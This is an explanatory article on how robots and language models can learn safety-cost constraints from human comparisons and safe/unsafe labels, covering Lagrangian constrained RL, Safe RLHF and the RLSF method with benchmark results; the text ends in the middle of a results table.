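# Learning robot safety constraints from human comparisons and safe/unsafe judgements

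## What does it mean to learn a safety constraint from human judgements?

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains robots and other agents by trial and error while limiting the harm they do along the way. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward, a number that scores each moment of behaviour, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a safety cost, and a limit on how much of it the robot may accumulate. Usually an engineer writes the cost by hand. A smaller line of work addresses cases where nobody can write it. Someone watches recordings of the robot and says which of two is better, or whether a single one is safe, and an algorithm fits a cost to the answers.

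### Reward, cost and the limit

A state describes the robot and its surroundings at one instant (joint angles, speed, distance to the nearest obstacle), and an action is what the robot does next. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, in practice a neural network that gives a probability to each possible action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions recorded when the policy runs, and a segment is a contiguous piece of a trajectory.

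The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which many papers take from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Each state and action together earn a reward r(s, a) and, on a separate account, a penalty c(s, a) from the cost function. Adding these up along a trajectory τ gives

R(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)  and  C(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)

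where the discount factor γ, a number just under 1, makes later steps count for less. At 0.99, a common setting, a cost 100 steps ahead weighs about 37% of a cost now. Constrained reinforcement learning is then the search for a policy that solves

maximise E[R(τ)]  subject to  E[C(τ)] ≤ d

where E is the average over many runs of the policy, C(τ) is the cumulative cost and d is the cost limit, which papers also call the threshold or the budget.

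A policy can satisfy a constraint on average cost and still occasionally be very unsafe. Suppose d is 20, and a policy has zero cost in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 200 in the tenth. Its average is 20, so it satisfies the constraint, even though the tenth run could endanger anyone near the robot. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, mentions stricter versions: a bound on the probability that the total cost exceeds some level, a bound on the average of the worst runs, or a separate bound in every state. The plain average remains the usual choice, including in most of the work on learned costs.

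Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a limit d on expected total cost hard if d is 0 and soft if d is above 0. When costs are never negative, a hard limit means the policy may never enter a state or take an action that carries any cost. A soft limit allows costly behaviour as long as the expected total stays within d. Safety rules are often hard in this sense, but training rarely achieves a literal zero. Anwar and colleagues trained with a very small positive limit because their network outputs costs strictly above zero, so no policy could have met a limit of exactly 0. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, learn a cost from safe/unsafe judgements. They score their hard-limit tasks by the number of violations divided by episode length, and treat rates below 1% as equally safe. Even when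 they gave a standard algorithm the true cost, its best run on one task had a violation rate of 3.91%.

### How training enforces the limit

The standard tool is the Lagrangian method, which folds the constraint into the objective by means of a multiplier λ:

E[R(τ)] − λ (E[C(τ)] − d)

The algorithm improves the policy on this combined score, measures how much cost the policy now incurs, and then moves the multiplier:

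new λ = max(0, λ + step × (measured cost − d))

Suppose the multiplier is 0.5, the step size is 0.05 and the cost limit is 20, and the latest batch of runs has an average cost of 30. The overshoot is 10, so the multiplier rises by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, to 1.0. Each unit of cost now cancels a whole unit of reward instead of half a unit, so some shortcuts through a danger zone are no longer worth taking. If the next batch averages 16, the multiplier falls to 0.8.

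The method is simple but sensitive to its settings. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 16 safe reinforcement learning algorithms in *Safety-Gymnasium* and found that a large update step makes the multiplier swing back and forth, while a small one slows learning. The safety cost tends to oscillate around the limit during training. Their default multiplier starts at 0.001, so the robot begins training with almost no weight on safety. A higher starting value makes early exploration safer but can stop the robot from learning the task.

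### Why keep the cost apart, and why it is hard to write

A cost limit states the safety requirement directly and lets the algorithm work out how to weigh cost against reward. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward would be simpler, but Ray and colleagues object that no designer can check before training which penalty size gives the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the robot may learn nothing. Even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not control how the robot behaves during training. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) gives the example of a car, which has to avoid collisions altogether rather than weigh them against a faster trip.

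Ray and colleagues also argue for separating "do"s from "don't"s because the "don't"s can be reused across tasks. A reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, but a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is a reasonable one. They also address the objection that constraints might only move the problem, since somebody still has to write the cost function and a mistake there is as dangerous as one in the reward. They answer that the techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs.

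Driving shows why one might want to learn a constraint from human judgements. Chirra and colleagues point out that a reward function for driving is easy to specify (the time taken to reach the destination), while a cost function would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and everything else that a passenger would call dangerous. It would also have to account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, which makes it slow to compute in a detailed simulator. And people disagree about where assertive driving becomes unsafe. Robots that work near people raise the same problem. A robot arm can avoid every collision and still swing past someone's face faster than they can tolerate, and no sensor measures what speed a person will tolerate. Ji and colleagues concede that their benchmark does not fully cover such human-centred constraints.

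### The older route: watching experts

Before anyone asked people to judge trajectories for this purpose, researchers tried to infer constraints from good behaviour. Chou and colleagues reasoned that if an expert takes a long route to a goal, the shorter routes must break some constraint. Their algorithm samples trajectories that beat the demonstration on the task objective, obey the robot's dynamics and share the demonstration's start and goal, and it marks them all as unsafe. It then divides the space into cells and solves an integer program to find a set of forbidden cells such that every sampled trajectory touches at least one and no demonstration touches any. The method requires knowing the task objective, the dynamics, and a bound on how far the expert falls short of optimal. Anwar and colleagues' method needs neither a model of the dynamics nor a grid. It trains a network to mark states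 and actions as allowed or forbidden by comparing the expert's trajectories with those of a policy trained under the current constraints, and it favours the smallest set of constraints that explains the difference. In their example, a simulator has two bridges, and the expert takes the longer one because in the real world a lion sits on the other. They still assume that the designer knows the reward, because without it the algorithm could not tell that the longer bridge was a detour.

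*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption as well. It summarises each demonstrated policy by its average features, such as speed or distance to other cars. If two policies respect the cost limits, so does any blend of them. Every policy whose averages lie inside the convex hull of the demonstrations (the smallest convex region that contains them) is therefore safe. The demonstrations need only be safe for this guarantee to hold, but the learned constraint is conservative, meaning it errs towards calling safe behaviour unsafe. The method assumes that the true costs are linear in features the designer already has, and it needs demonstrations varied enough to give the robot a useful range of policies. The paper also proves that inverse reinforcement learning, which explains an expert's behaviour by a reward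 alone, can return rewards whose best policies are unsafe. This is because some constrained problems have only randomised optimal policies, while a problem with only a reward always has a deterministic one. The proof gives a stronger reason than convenience for keeping the cost separate from the reward.

Learning from demonstrations assumes that a competent person can do the task and that someone can record it. Chirra and colleagues note that this assumption fails in robotic manipulation, because the human and the robot have different bodies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) adds that detailed expert demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect. With judgements, the robot supplies the behaviour, and the person only has to choose between two recordings or say whether one is safe. Chirra and colleagues ask for binary answers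 because people find a yes or no easier to give than a number, and give it more consistently. One judgement therefore probably takes less human time than one demonstration. It is less clear which approach takes less time in total, since a method may need a great many judgements. Chirra and colleagues simulated their evaluator, so they could not measure human time. Another drawback is that a person can only mark behaviour as unsafe after a real or simulated robot has done it.

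### From comparisons to a cost

A comparison is a judgement that one of two trajectories is better, on a stated criterion or overall. The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired contests. In its most common use in machine learning, which Li and colleagues trace to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, the numbers are rewards. A neural network gives each state and action an estimated reward, the estimates add up to a score R̂(τ) for the trajectory, and the model puts the chance that a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 at

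P(τ₁ preferred) = σ(R̂(τ₁) − R̂(τ₂)),  with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the answers people actually gave as probable as possible, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

−[μ₁ log P(τ₁ preferred) + μ₂ log P(τ₂ preferred)]

averaged over all the comparisons, where μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose trajectory 1, and the other way round if they chose trajectory 2. With a lead of 2 for trajectory 1, the loss is about 0.13 if the person agrees and 2.13 if they do not, so a confident mistake moves the network much further than a confident success. A reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the learned reward as it would any other.

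To learn a cost, Li and colleagues swap the order of the subtraction, because lower is now better:

P(τ₁ preferred) = σ(Ĉ(τ₂) − Ĉ(τ₁))

The loss depends only on the difference between the two costs being compared, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged. Methods of this kind therefore also collect safety labels, judgements that a single trajectory or segment is safe or unsafe, to give the scale a fixed reference point.

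A constraint consists of a cost function and a limit, and methods differ in which of these they learn from human judgements. Chirra and colleagues take the limit as known and learn only the cost, which is 0 or 1 for each state and action. Li and colleagues treat both as unknown. They set the limit on the learned cost to 0 and train the network to give trajectories labelled safe a cost of 0 or less and those labelled unsafe a cost above 0, so the real limit remains implicit in the labels.

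### The benchmark behind most of the numbers

Researchers have tested these ideas mainly in simulation, often in Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji and colleagues built on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). Safety Gym had 18 main environments, each with a reward and separate costs, and it randomised the layout for every episode so that a policy could not memorise a route. Safety-Gymnasium kept the three original robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo), added a racing car and an ant, and widened the range of tasks.

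In Goal, the robot drives to a target, which then reappears somewhere else. In Push, it moves a box to the target. In Button, it must touch whichever of several buttons is lit. Sources of cost in these navigation tasks include hazards (areas of floor the robot should not enter), pillars, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. In Circle, the robot earns reward by moving along a circle, part of which lies beyond walls it may not cross. The velocity tasks use simulated walking and running bodies such as HalfCheetah and Humanoid, which earn more reward the faster they go and incur cost for going too fast.

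The table gives the average reward and cost per episode that Ji and colleagues measured for two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard algorithm that ignores cost. PPO-Lag adds a Lagrangian multiplier to PPO and, here, uses the suite's default cost limit of 25.

| Task | PPO: reward | PPO: cost | PPO-Lag: reward | PPO-Lag: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Goal | 32.6 | 58.9 | 14.6 | 9.8 |
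| Car Push | 1.13 | 181.0 | 0.49 | 19.6 |
| Car Button | 15.7 | 398.8 | 0.11 | 11.9 |
| Car Circle | 21.9 | 208.7 | 17.9 | 20.6 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 7,014 | 933 | 3,025 | 0 |

The constraint works as intended in all five rows, but the amount of reward lost varies enormously. The car keeps most of its reward in Circle, but in Button it meets the limit by achieving almost nothing. A table that reported only cost would make the Button result look like a success. PPO-Lag also doesn't always stay within the limit. On the Goal task with the Point robot, it averaged a cost of 37.6 against the same limit of 25.

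Papers also choose their own limits. For Goal, Chirra and colleagues allow a cost of 40 and Li and colleagues allow 20, so a policy that averages 30 passes in one paper and fails in the other. These limits make the tasks hard enough to tell algorithms apart, but they don't represent an acceptable amount of physical danger.

Because the simulator contains a true cost function, researchers can train the same algorithm on the true cost and see how close the learned cost comes. Both papers use PPO-Lag with the true cost as this oracle baseline. Even the oracle can exceed the cost limit. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it averaged 20.7 on Goal, where the limit was 20, and 36.2 on Push, where the limit was 35. Chirra and colleagues compare their method's average over six runs with the oracle's best run, which puts their method at a disadvantage.

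The true cost can also supply the judgements, and this use matters more for how far the results carry over to real robots. Chirra and colleagues wrote a script that reads the simulator's cost and answers "safe" or "unsafe" in place of a person. Scripted labels are free, unaffected by fatigue and consistent, and they always agree with the function later used to evaluate the policy. Li and colleagues name the assumption of noise-free, consistent feedback as a limitation of their method. Chirra and colleagues write that real evaluators are often noisy and that experiments with human subjects would be a valuable next step.

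## Why can't comparisons alone tell a robot what is acceptable?

A simulator's true cost function comes with a limit that somebody chose, but a person comparing two recordings of a robot doesn't supply one. She can say that one run was less dangerous than the other whether both were fine or both were alarming. A cost learned from her answers therefore also lacks a limit, and collecting more comparisons does not add one.

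### The missing constant

Suppose a delivery robot makes three equally long runs, A, B and C, down a corridor with people in it. Their true cumulative costs are 2, 6 and 14, and the cost limit is 5, so only run A is acceptable. Two networks have each learned a cost from comparisons. Both use the conventional limit of 0 on the learned cost, so a run counts as unsafe when its learned cost is above 0.

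| Run | True cost | Strict network | Lax network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (safe) | −3 (safe) | −5 (safe) |
| B | 6 (unsafe) | 1 (unsafe) | −1 (safe) |
| C | 14 (unsafe) | 9 (unsafe) | 7 (unsafe) |

The gap between A and B is 4 in every column, so under the Bradley–Terry model both networks predict that a person will prefer A to B with probability σ(4), about 98.2%. They also agree on the other two pairs, where the gaps are 8 and 12. Any set of comparisons among these runs therefore gives both networks the same loss, so training on them can't favor either network. But the strict network subtracts the correct limit of 5 from every true cost, while the lax one subtracts 7 and would let the robot repeat run B.

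The same holds for any constant k added to every cumulative cost, because it cancels in the subtraction:

σ((Ĉ(τ₂) + k) − (Ĉ(τ₁) + k)) = σ(Ĉ(τ₂) − Ĉ(τ₁))

A network that scores each step separately can easily produce this shift. When every segment has T steps and there is no discounting, adding k/T to each step's cost adds k to every segment's total.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that no amount of preference data can distinguish two reward functions that produce the same preferences over trajectories. They add that this ambiguity does no harm if every function that fits the data leads to the same result in use. A constant missing from every run's total therefore does no harm when the learned function is a reward, because a robot that maximises reward behaves the same if every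 run is worth ten points more. It matters when the function is a cost, because training compares the total cost with a fixed number, so methods for learning constraints have to find the constant.

Comparisons may not even reveal how far apart two costs are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, we estimate that gap from how often people pick the worse run. They do so about 1.8% of the time when the gap is 4, and about six times in a million when it is 12, which no dataset of ordinary size can distinguish from never. If a script always picks the run with the lower true cost, its answers reveal only the order of the runs, and any cost function that preserves that order fits them. Li and colleagues point out that this matters for constrained training because the constraint is on the average cost, and two sets of costs can rank every run identically but have different averages.

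### When the segments differ in length

If some segments are longer than others, a constant added to the cost of every step no longer cancels. Suppose a 10-step segment and a 50-step segment each have a true total cost of 5, so people choose each one half the time. Adding 0.1 to the cost of every step raises the totals to 6 and 10, and the model then predicts that people will choose the shorter segment 98.2% of the time. That prediction doesn't match their choices, so training corrects the shift. Comparisons between segments of different lengths can therefore determine where zero lies on the per-step cost scale.

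Comparisons don't reveal how much cost is acceptable. Even a perfectly accurate cost function would only assign a run a cost, such as 6, without showing whether 6 is too much.

Folding the limit into the learned cost can also cause errors when episodes differ in length. With episodes of 50 steps, a limit of 5 becomes a deduction of 0.1 per step. If an episode ends after 10 steps with a true cost of 3, its deduction is only 1. Its learned cost is then 2, which is above zero, so it is classed as unsafe although it is within the limit. An episode of 100 steps with a true cost of 8 has a deduction of 10 and a learned cost of −2, so it is classed as safe although it exceeds the limit. The network can avoid both errors only if it can put the whole deduction on a step that occurs exactly once in every episode, such as the first.

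### A safety label as a comparison with the limit

The usual repair is to collect safety labels as well. A label fits into the Bradley–Terry model if it counts as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory that sits exactly at the limit. Call it τ_lim. Its true cost is d and its learned cost is 0. Calling a trajectory safe then means preferring it to τ_lim, and Li and colleagues write the probability as

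P(τ is safe) = σ(Ĉ(τ_lim) − Ĉ(τ)) = σ(−Ĉ(τ))

Nobody has to find or film the imaginary trajectory, because only its score enters the formula. A run exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of a "safe" label, and a run with a learned cost of −3 has a 95% chance. The loss for one label is

−[ε log σ(−Ĉ(τ)) + (1 − ε) log σ(Ĉ(τ))]

where ε is 1 for a safe label and 0 for an unsafe one. Training adds this to the comparison loss.

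In the corridor example, the comparisons could not separate the strict network from the lax one, but the labels can. Run A is labelled safe, and B and C unsafe. The strict network's losses on the three runs are about 0.049, 0.313 and 0.0001, a total of 0.36. The lax network's are 0.007, 1.313 and 0.001, a total of 1.32. Nearly all of the difference comes from run B, which the lax network wrongly classifies as safe.

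The three labels, though, show only that the limit lies somewhere from 2 up to 6. If training keeps the gaps between the runs and shifts all three scores together, the loss is lowest, at about 0.25, when the scores are close to −2, 2 and 10. That corresponds to a limit of 4, near the middle of that range. Here the error happens to be cautious. But if the highest-cost safe run had a cost of 4 and the lowest-cost unsafe run a cost of 14, the middle would be 9, and the robot could treat a run with a cost of 8 as safe. Labels on borderline runs are therefore much more useful than labels on obviously safe or unsafe runs. Li and colleagues also add a margin, the dead zone, to the unsafe half of the loss so that the learned costs do not understate danger.

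The labels also differ from the constraint because a person judges one run at a time, while the constraint applies to an average over runs and so allows occasional bad ones. Under the strict network's scores, a policy that produces one run like C for every three like A satisfies the constraint, even though the person labelled C unsafe.

### The method began with language models

The construction comes from work on chatbots. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard procedure for fine-tuning a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. In RLHF, annotators usually give a single overall preference. On some prompts, such as a request for advice on becoming a serial killer, the more detailed answer is more helpful and the refusal is less harmful, so annotators have to decide how to weigh helpfulness against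 harmlessness.

Dai and colleagues had annotators label a question and its answer safe only if the pair posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. The annotators then ranked answers to the same question by harmlessness and, independently, by helpfulness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They trained a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels together, using the loss described above with a "virtual response" in place of τ_lim.

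The 70 annotators were chosen from about 200 applicants and had matched at least 90% of the researchers' answer key. When Dai and colleagues repeated the first round with one overall preference, agreement between annotators was 61.65%. With separate questions, it was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety.

Safe RLHF put the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca-7B through three rounds of labelling and constrained training, with new adversarial prompts written before the second and third rounds. On the paper's own evaluation prompts, human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also rated the final model more helpful than the original. Across the rounds, the cost model correctly predicted 74% to 76% of the test rankings and 85% to 96% of the safety labels.

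In an ablation directly relevant to robots, Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only on safety labels, and harmlessness improved much less. Their explanation is that comparisons indicate which direction training should move in, while labels indicate when it has gone far enough. A slightly unsafe answer and a horrific one get the same label, so labels alone give weak guidance when answers are unsafe.

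Dai and colleagues also moved the cost limit away from the annotators' line between safe and unsafe answers. They required an average learned cost of at most 0 in the first round and at most −3 in the other two. By the logistic formula, an answer with a cost of −3 has a 95% chance of being labelled safe, so the later limit added a safety margin that did not come from the labels. They wanted every answer to meet the limit, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and constrained the average instead. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) objects that safe answers can offset unsafe ones in an average, and applies the constraint to every prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for giving no formal guarantee on how likely the trained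 model is to satisfy its constraint.

Learning a cost for a robot is quite different from learning one for a chatbot, even though the formulas are shared, because small errors add up over the robot's many steps. In Safe RLHF, the cost model scores a complete answer once, at its last token (the last word or piece of a word), and every earlier token has a cost of zero. Each conversation is one question and one answer, so the whole answer is in effect a single action, after which the episode ends. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, describe this as a contextual bandit, a problem where each decision stands alone. A robot's action changes the state it has to act in next, and training needs a cost at every step. An error of 0.01 in the score of a chatbot's answer stays 0.01, but if a robot's learned cost is too low by 0.01 per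 step, the total over 1,000 steps is too low by 10, which is two fifths of Safety-Gymnasium's default limit of 25. Gong and colleagues also object that cost comparisons are scarce and expensive to collect, and their own method doesn't use them.

### Why a limit and not a heavier penalty

If safety labels are needed only to locate the limit, one could avoid them by dropping the limit and subtracting the learned cost from the reward with a fixed weight. Adding a constant to every cost would then do no harm. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. The moderate ones, 1 and 2, still did worse than the Lagrangian method, which enforces a limit, with GPT-4 as judge.

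Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, give a reason that matters more for robots, which have to do many tasks. A weight sets how much reward makes up for each unit of cost, and it stops being right when the task changes. Suppose the weight is 2 and a dangerous shortcut has a cost of 3, so the penalty is 6. The robot avoids the shortcut in a task where it would gain 5 in reward, but takes it in a new task where it would gain 8. A cost limit of 2 rules out the shortcut in both tasks.

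They demonstrated this in a simulator of a three-lane highway. The cost covered six faults, including leaving the road, speeding, driving backwards and coming too close to other cars, and its limit was 1. In the base task, the car had to hold a target speed. One variant changed the goal, so the car had to pull over to the right. Another kept the goal but blocked the road with three vehicles. A penalty tuned for the base task was too strong in the first variant, where the car failed to pull over, and too weak in the second, where the car still tried to drive through the other vehicles to keep its speed. With the same cost and limit in all three scenarios, the car pulled over safely in the first variant and stopped before the blockage in the second. When the researchers tried a range of penalty weights, each scenario needed a different weight to bring the cost under 1, and even the smallest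 weight that did so gave less reward than using the limit.

This is good evidence that a limit is the better format, with two qualifications. The experiment used the simulator's true cost, so it did not test whether a learned cost would transfer as well. The researchers also chose to use the same cost and limit in all three scenarios, without asking passengers whether they would set the same limit on a blocked road as on an open one. Research on constraints learned from demonstrations gives some support for transfer. In their later work on demonstrations, Lindner and colleagues found that learned driving constraints carried over to new tasks and environments where inverse reinforcement learning often did poorly. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) reports that a robot carrying a tray kept to a learned constraint when it met a T-shaped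 object it had not seen before.

The 2022 paper also shows how to use labels efficiently. The car must choose one controller from a fixed set. The reward of each is known, and each query returns a noisy judgement of whether one controller is acceptable. Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues assume that the cost is a weighted sum of known features, and treat an unknown limit as one more constant to estimate. Judgements of single controllers can identify that constant, which comparisons could not. Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each controller's cost. It drops every controller that is clearly unacceptable, and every one whose reward is no better than that of a controller already found to be acceptable. It queries only the rest and stops when none are left.

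In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the inverse square of the smallest distance between a controller and the limit, so halving that distance means about four times as many queries. In the driving task, the version with a guarantee needed around 100,000 queries. A version with narrower, hand-tuned confidence intervals needed around 1,000 and still found the right controller in the tests, but without the guarantee. At ten seconds per answer, the first would take a person about 280 hours and the second under three. No human rater took part in the experiment. The answers came from a formula that turned the true cost into a probability of yes or no.

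### When people draw the line in different places

All of this assumes that everyone shares one limit. Suppose Anna and Ben watch the corridor runs and rank them identically, with A best and C worst, but Anna tolerates a cost of up to 5 and Ben up to 9. Their disagreement shows up only in their safety labels for run B, which Anna calls unsafe and Ben calls safe.

If training pools Anna's and Ben's labels, the loss is lowest when run B has a learned cost of about 0, which corresponds to a limit of about 6. That is too lax for Anna and too strict for Ben. The limit is about 6, rather than the average of their limits, 7, because B is the run they disagree about. A different set of recordings would have moved it.

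The pooled model also does not distinguish runs that everyone is unsure about from runs that half the people are certain are unsafe, since both can get a predicted 50% chance of a safe label. This matters for a robot that works beside one person all day, because that person may be in the half that objects every time. One remedy is a stricter rule, like the one Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues illustrate with a cookie that at least 95% of customers must like. For robot runs, the same rule would require a learned cost of about −2.9 or less. Another remedy is to learn one shared cost function and a separate limit for each person. If people agree on the ranking, they differ only in the limit, so a new user would only need to label enough runs to estimate it.

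The largest relevant dataset, which again concerns chatbots, gives that remedy little support. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected safety labels on 333,963 question-and-answer pairs under the same scheme as Safe RLHF. Annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.91% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. The rules of the task may partly explain the difference. Annotators had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, so the hard comparisons were between two safe answers or two unsafe ones. They also had 14 written categories that defined what counted as unsafe.

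Even with those categories, nearly one judgement in five differed. *CourtGuard* (2026) takes this to mean that many cases are borderline by nature, and that their labels flip when the written policy changes. There is usually no written policy on how close a robot may pass to someone's face, so people could well disagree more about that limit than they did about text.

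## How does one safe/unsafe label on a whole trajectory become a cost for each moment?

Constrained training needs a cost at every step, but a person who watches a recording usually gives one label for all of it. Suppose a delivery robot's run lasts 500 steps, and for 5 of them the robot passes much too close to someone's legs. The person correctly labels the run unsafe, but the label doesn't identify the 5 steps. An algorithm that assigns a cost to all 500 will teach the robot to avoid 495 harmless steps. Researchers call the problem of finding the responsible steps credit assignment.

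A "safe" label carries more information than an "unsafe" one. If a run counts as safe only when nothing unsafe happens in it, a "safe" label means that all 500 steps were safe. The best-known method for learning a cost from such labels depends on this difference.

### From segment labels to step labels

Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), by Chirra and colleagues, alternates between two stages. First, the robot makes a batch of runs with its current policy, and an evaluator judges some of them. Then a neural network learns a cost from all the judgements so far, and PPO-Lag uses that cost to improve the policy.

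The evaluator watches a whole trajectory, then labels it as safe or unsafe in contiguous segments of k steps. A segment is unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. Chirra and colleagues chose this strict rule because they expected people to be less consistent if they had to count unsafe states or use their own judgement. A segment can range from one step to the whole episode. Shorter segments make it easier to work out which states were unsafe, but they require more labels.

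Let p(s, a) be the estimated probability that a step is safe. The rule then implies

p(segment is safe) = p(s₁, a₁) × p(s₂, a₂) × … × p(s_k, a_k)

Training the network to make the evaluator's labels as probable as possible under this formula fails on long segments. An unsafe segment adds −log(1 − product) to the loss. If every step in a 200-step segment has p = 0.98, the product is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.018, so the predicted chance of an unsafe label is 98.2% even though each step is predicted to be almost certainly safe. If the label is unsafe, the loss is already close to zero, so training changes almost nothing and doesn't identify the bad step. Chirra and colleagues found that the gradients, which determine how much the network changes, vanished or exploded within a few training steps with this loss.

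They therefore replace 1 − Πp in the loss, the probability that at least one step is unsafe, with Π(1 − p), the probability that every step is unsafe. The replacement is never larger, because if every step is unsafe then at least one is, so the new loss is an upper bound on the old one. The bound can be loose. For a two-step segment with p = 0.9 and p = 0.2, the probability falls from 0.82 to 0.08 and the loss rises from 0.20 to 2.53.

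The replacement turns the loss into a sum with one term per step. In effect, each step takes the label of its segment, and the network learns to classify single steps. Many of these step labels are wrong because safe steps are sometimes labelled "unsafe", but truly unsafe steps are never labelled "safe".

### The cut at one half

Let d_g be how often a particular state and action occurs in segments labelled safe, and d_b how often it occurs in segments labelled unsafe. Its share of the loss is −[d_g log p + d_b log(1 − p)], which is lowest at

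p* = d_g / (d_g + d_b)

The learned cost is 1 where p* is below one half and 0 elsewhere. An unsafe step never occurs in a safe segment, so its p* is 0 and its cost is always 1. A safe step that occurs 30 times in safe segments and 50 times in unsafe ones has a p* of 30/80 = 0.375, so its cost is also 1, which is wrong. If the counts were reversed, p* would be 0.625 and the cost would correctly be 0.

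Longer segments make this error more common. Suppose every step independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe. The chance that all the other steps in a safe step's segment are also safe is then 91% for a 10-step segment, 61% for 50 steps and 37% for 100 steps. Beyond about 70 steps it drops below one half, and the learned cost would be 1 everywhere. Long segments work better than this calculation suggests because real violations cluster in particular places and the policy becomes safer during training. In the slides for their paper, Chirra and colleagues say every safe state must get at least one "safe" label, which only one-step segments guarantee. But the cut at one half requires each safe state to get at least as many "safe" labels as "unsafe" ones.

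Chirra and colleagues can prove that the learned cost is conservative because its only errors are safe steps marked as costly. The learned cumulative cost exceeds the true one by the expected discounted number of visits to these steps. For example, if a policy averages 20 truly costly steps per episode and 12 safe steps marked as costly, its learned cost without discounting is 32 and its true cost is 20. Any policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit therefore keeps the true cost within it too.

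The proof assumes that the evaluator has labelled every state, that every label is correct and that training finds the exact optimum. Each assumption is doubtful for a real robot:

- A state that nobody has labelled has no p*, because both counts are zero. The network still produces a number for it, and nothing makes that number err on the side of caution. A robot meets new states whenever its policy changes.
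- The cut at one half does give some protection against wrong labels. If the evaluator misses an unsafe step in 10 segments out of 100, its p* is 0.1 and it keeps its cost. But people's mistakes are often systematic. If a dangerous contact is too brief to notice on video, most evaluators will miss it most of the time, and its cost will be 0.
- A robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the network has to generalise from similar ones. A step just inside a hazard looks much like the many safe steps just outside it, and the network may classify it as safe.

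Even if all three held, the policy would still have to stay within the learned limit, which Lagrangian training doesn't ensure. The proof is therefore a good reason to expect RLSF to overestimate danger more often than underestimate it, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

Training can make the overestimate worse. When Chirra and colleagues kept only the most recent 100,000 steps of labelled data, about two rounds' worth, the policies became overly conservative. They suspect a feedback loop in which the robot avoids situations where the estimated cost is too high, so it never collects the labels that would correct the estimate. Estimates that are too low do get corrected, because the robot still enters those situations, but it has to act unsafely to get the labels.

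### Choosing which runs to show

Judging every run would take too many answers, so RLSF shows the evaluator only runs with at least a set number of novel states. To find these states, it multiplies each state by a random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results, so similar states tend to get the same string of signs. A table records how often each string has appeared in runs already judged, and a state is novel if its string has a count of zero. As the policy stabilizes, fewer runs qualify, so the number of questions falls without a preset schedule.

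Chirra and colleagues compared novelty sampling with choosing runs at random and with entropy sampling, which picks the runs where the classifier's predictions for each step are least certain. Novelty sampling used about 1,950 queries on average, and the alternatives had a budget of 2,000. Over three seeds (repeat runs with different random starting points), entropy sampling beat random sampling, and novelty sampling beat both. Novelty sampling also did best on a second task, with about 3,600 queries against 4,000. This is a little surprising because entropy sampling ought to find the borderline runs, whose labels are the most useful for locating a limit. Chirra and colleagues note that neural networks estimate their own uncertainty poorly, which may be the reason.

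When segments are short, each query needs many labels, so the number of queries understates the work. On the Goal task with the Point robot, the evaluator saw about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps each and labelled every step, for a total of 7.9 million judgements. At one judgement per second, this would take a person about 2,200 hours. On the tasks with one label per episode, RLSF needed between about 650 and 4,200 labels, which a small team could provide.

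### How close RLSF comes to the true cost

A script supplied every label in these experiments. The table compares RLSF, averaged over six seeds, with the best run of the oracle baseline. The safety columns give the violation rate for tasks with a hard limit and the average cumulative cost for the other tasks.

| Task | Steps per label | Oracle: reward | Oracle: safety | RLSF: reward | RLSF: safety |
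|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 | 45.3 | 0.4% | 36.4 | 1.9% |
| Car Circle | 500 | 14.3 | 0.84% | 9.4 | 0.54% |
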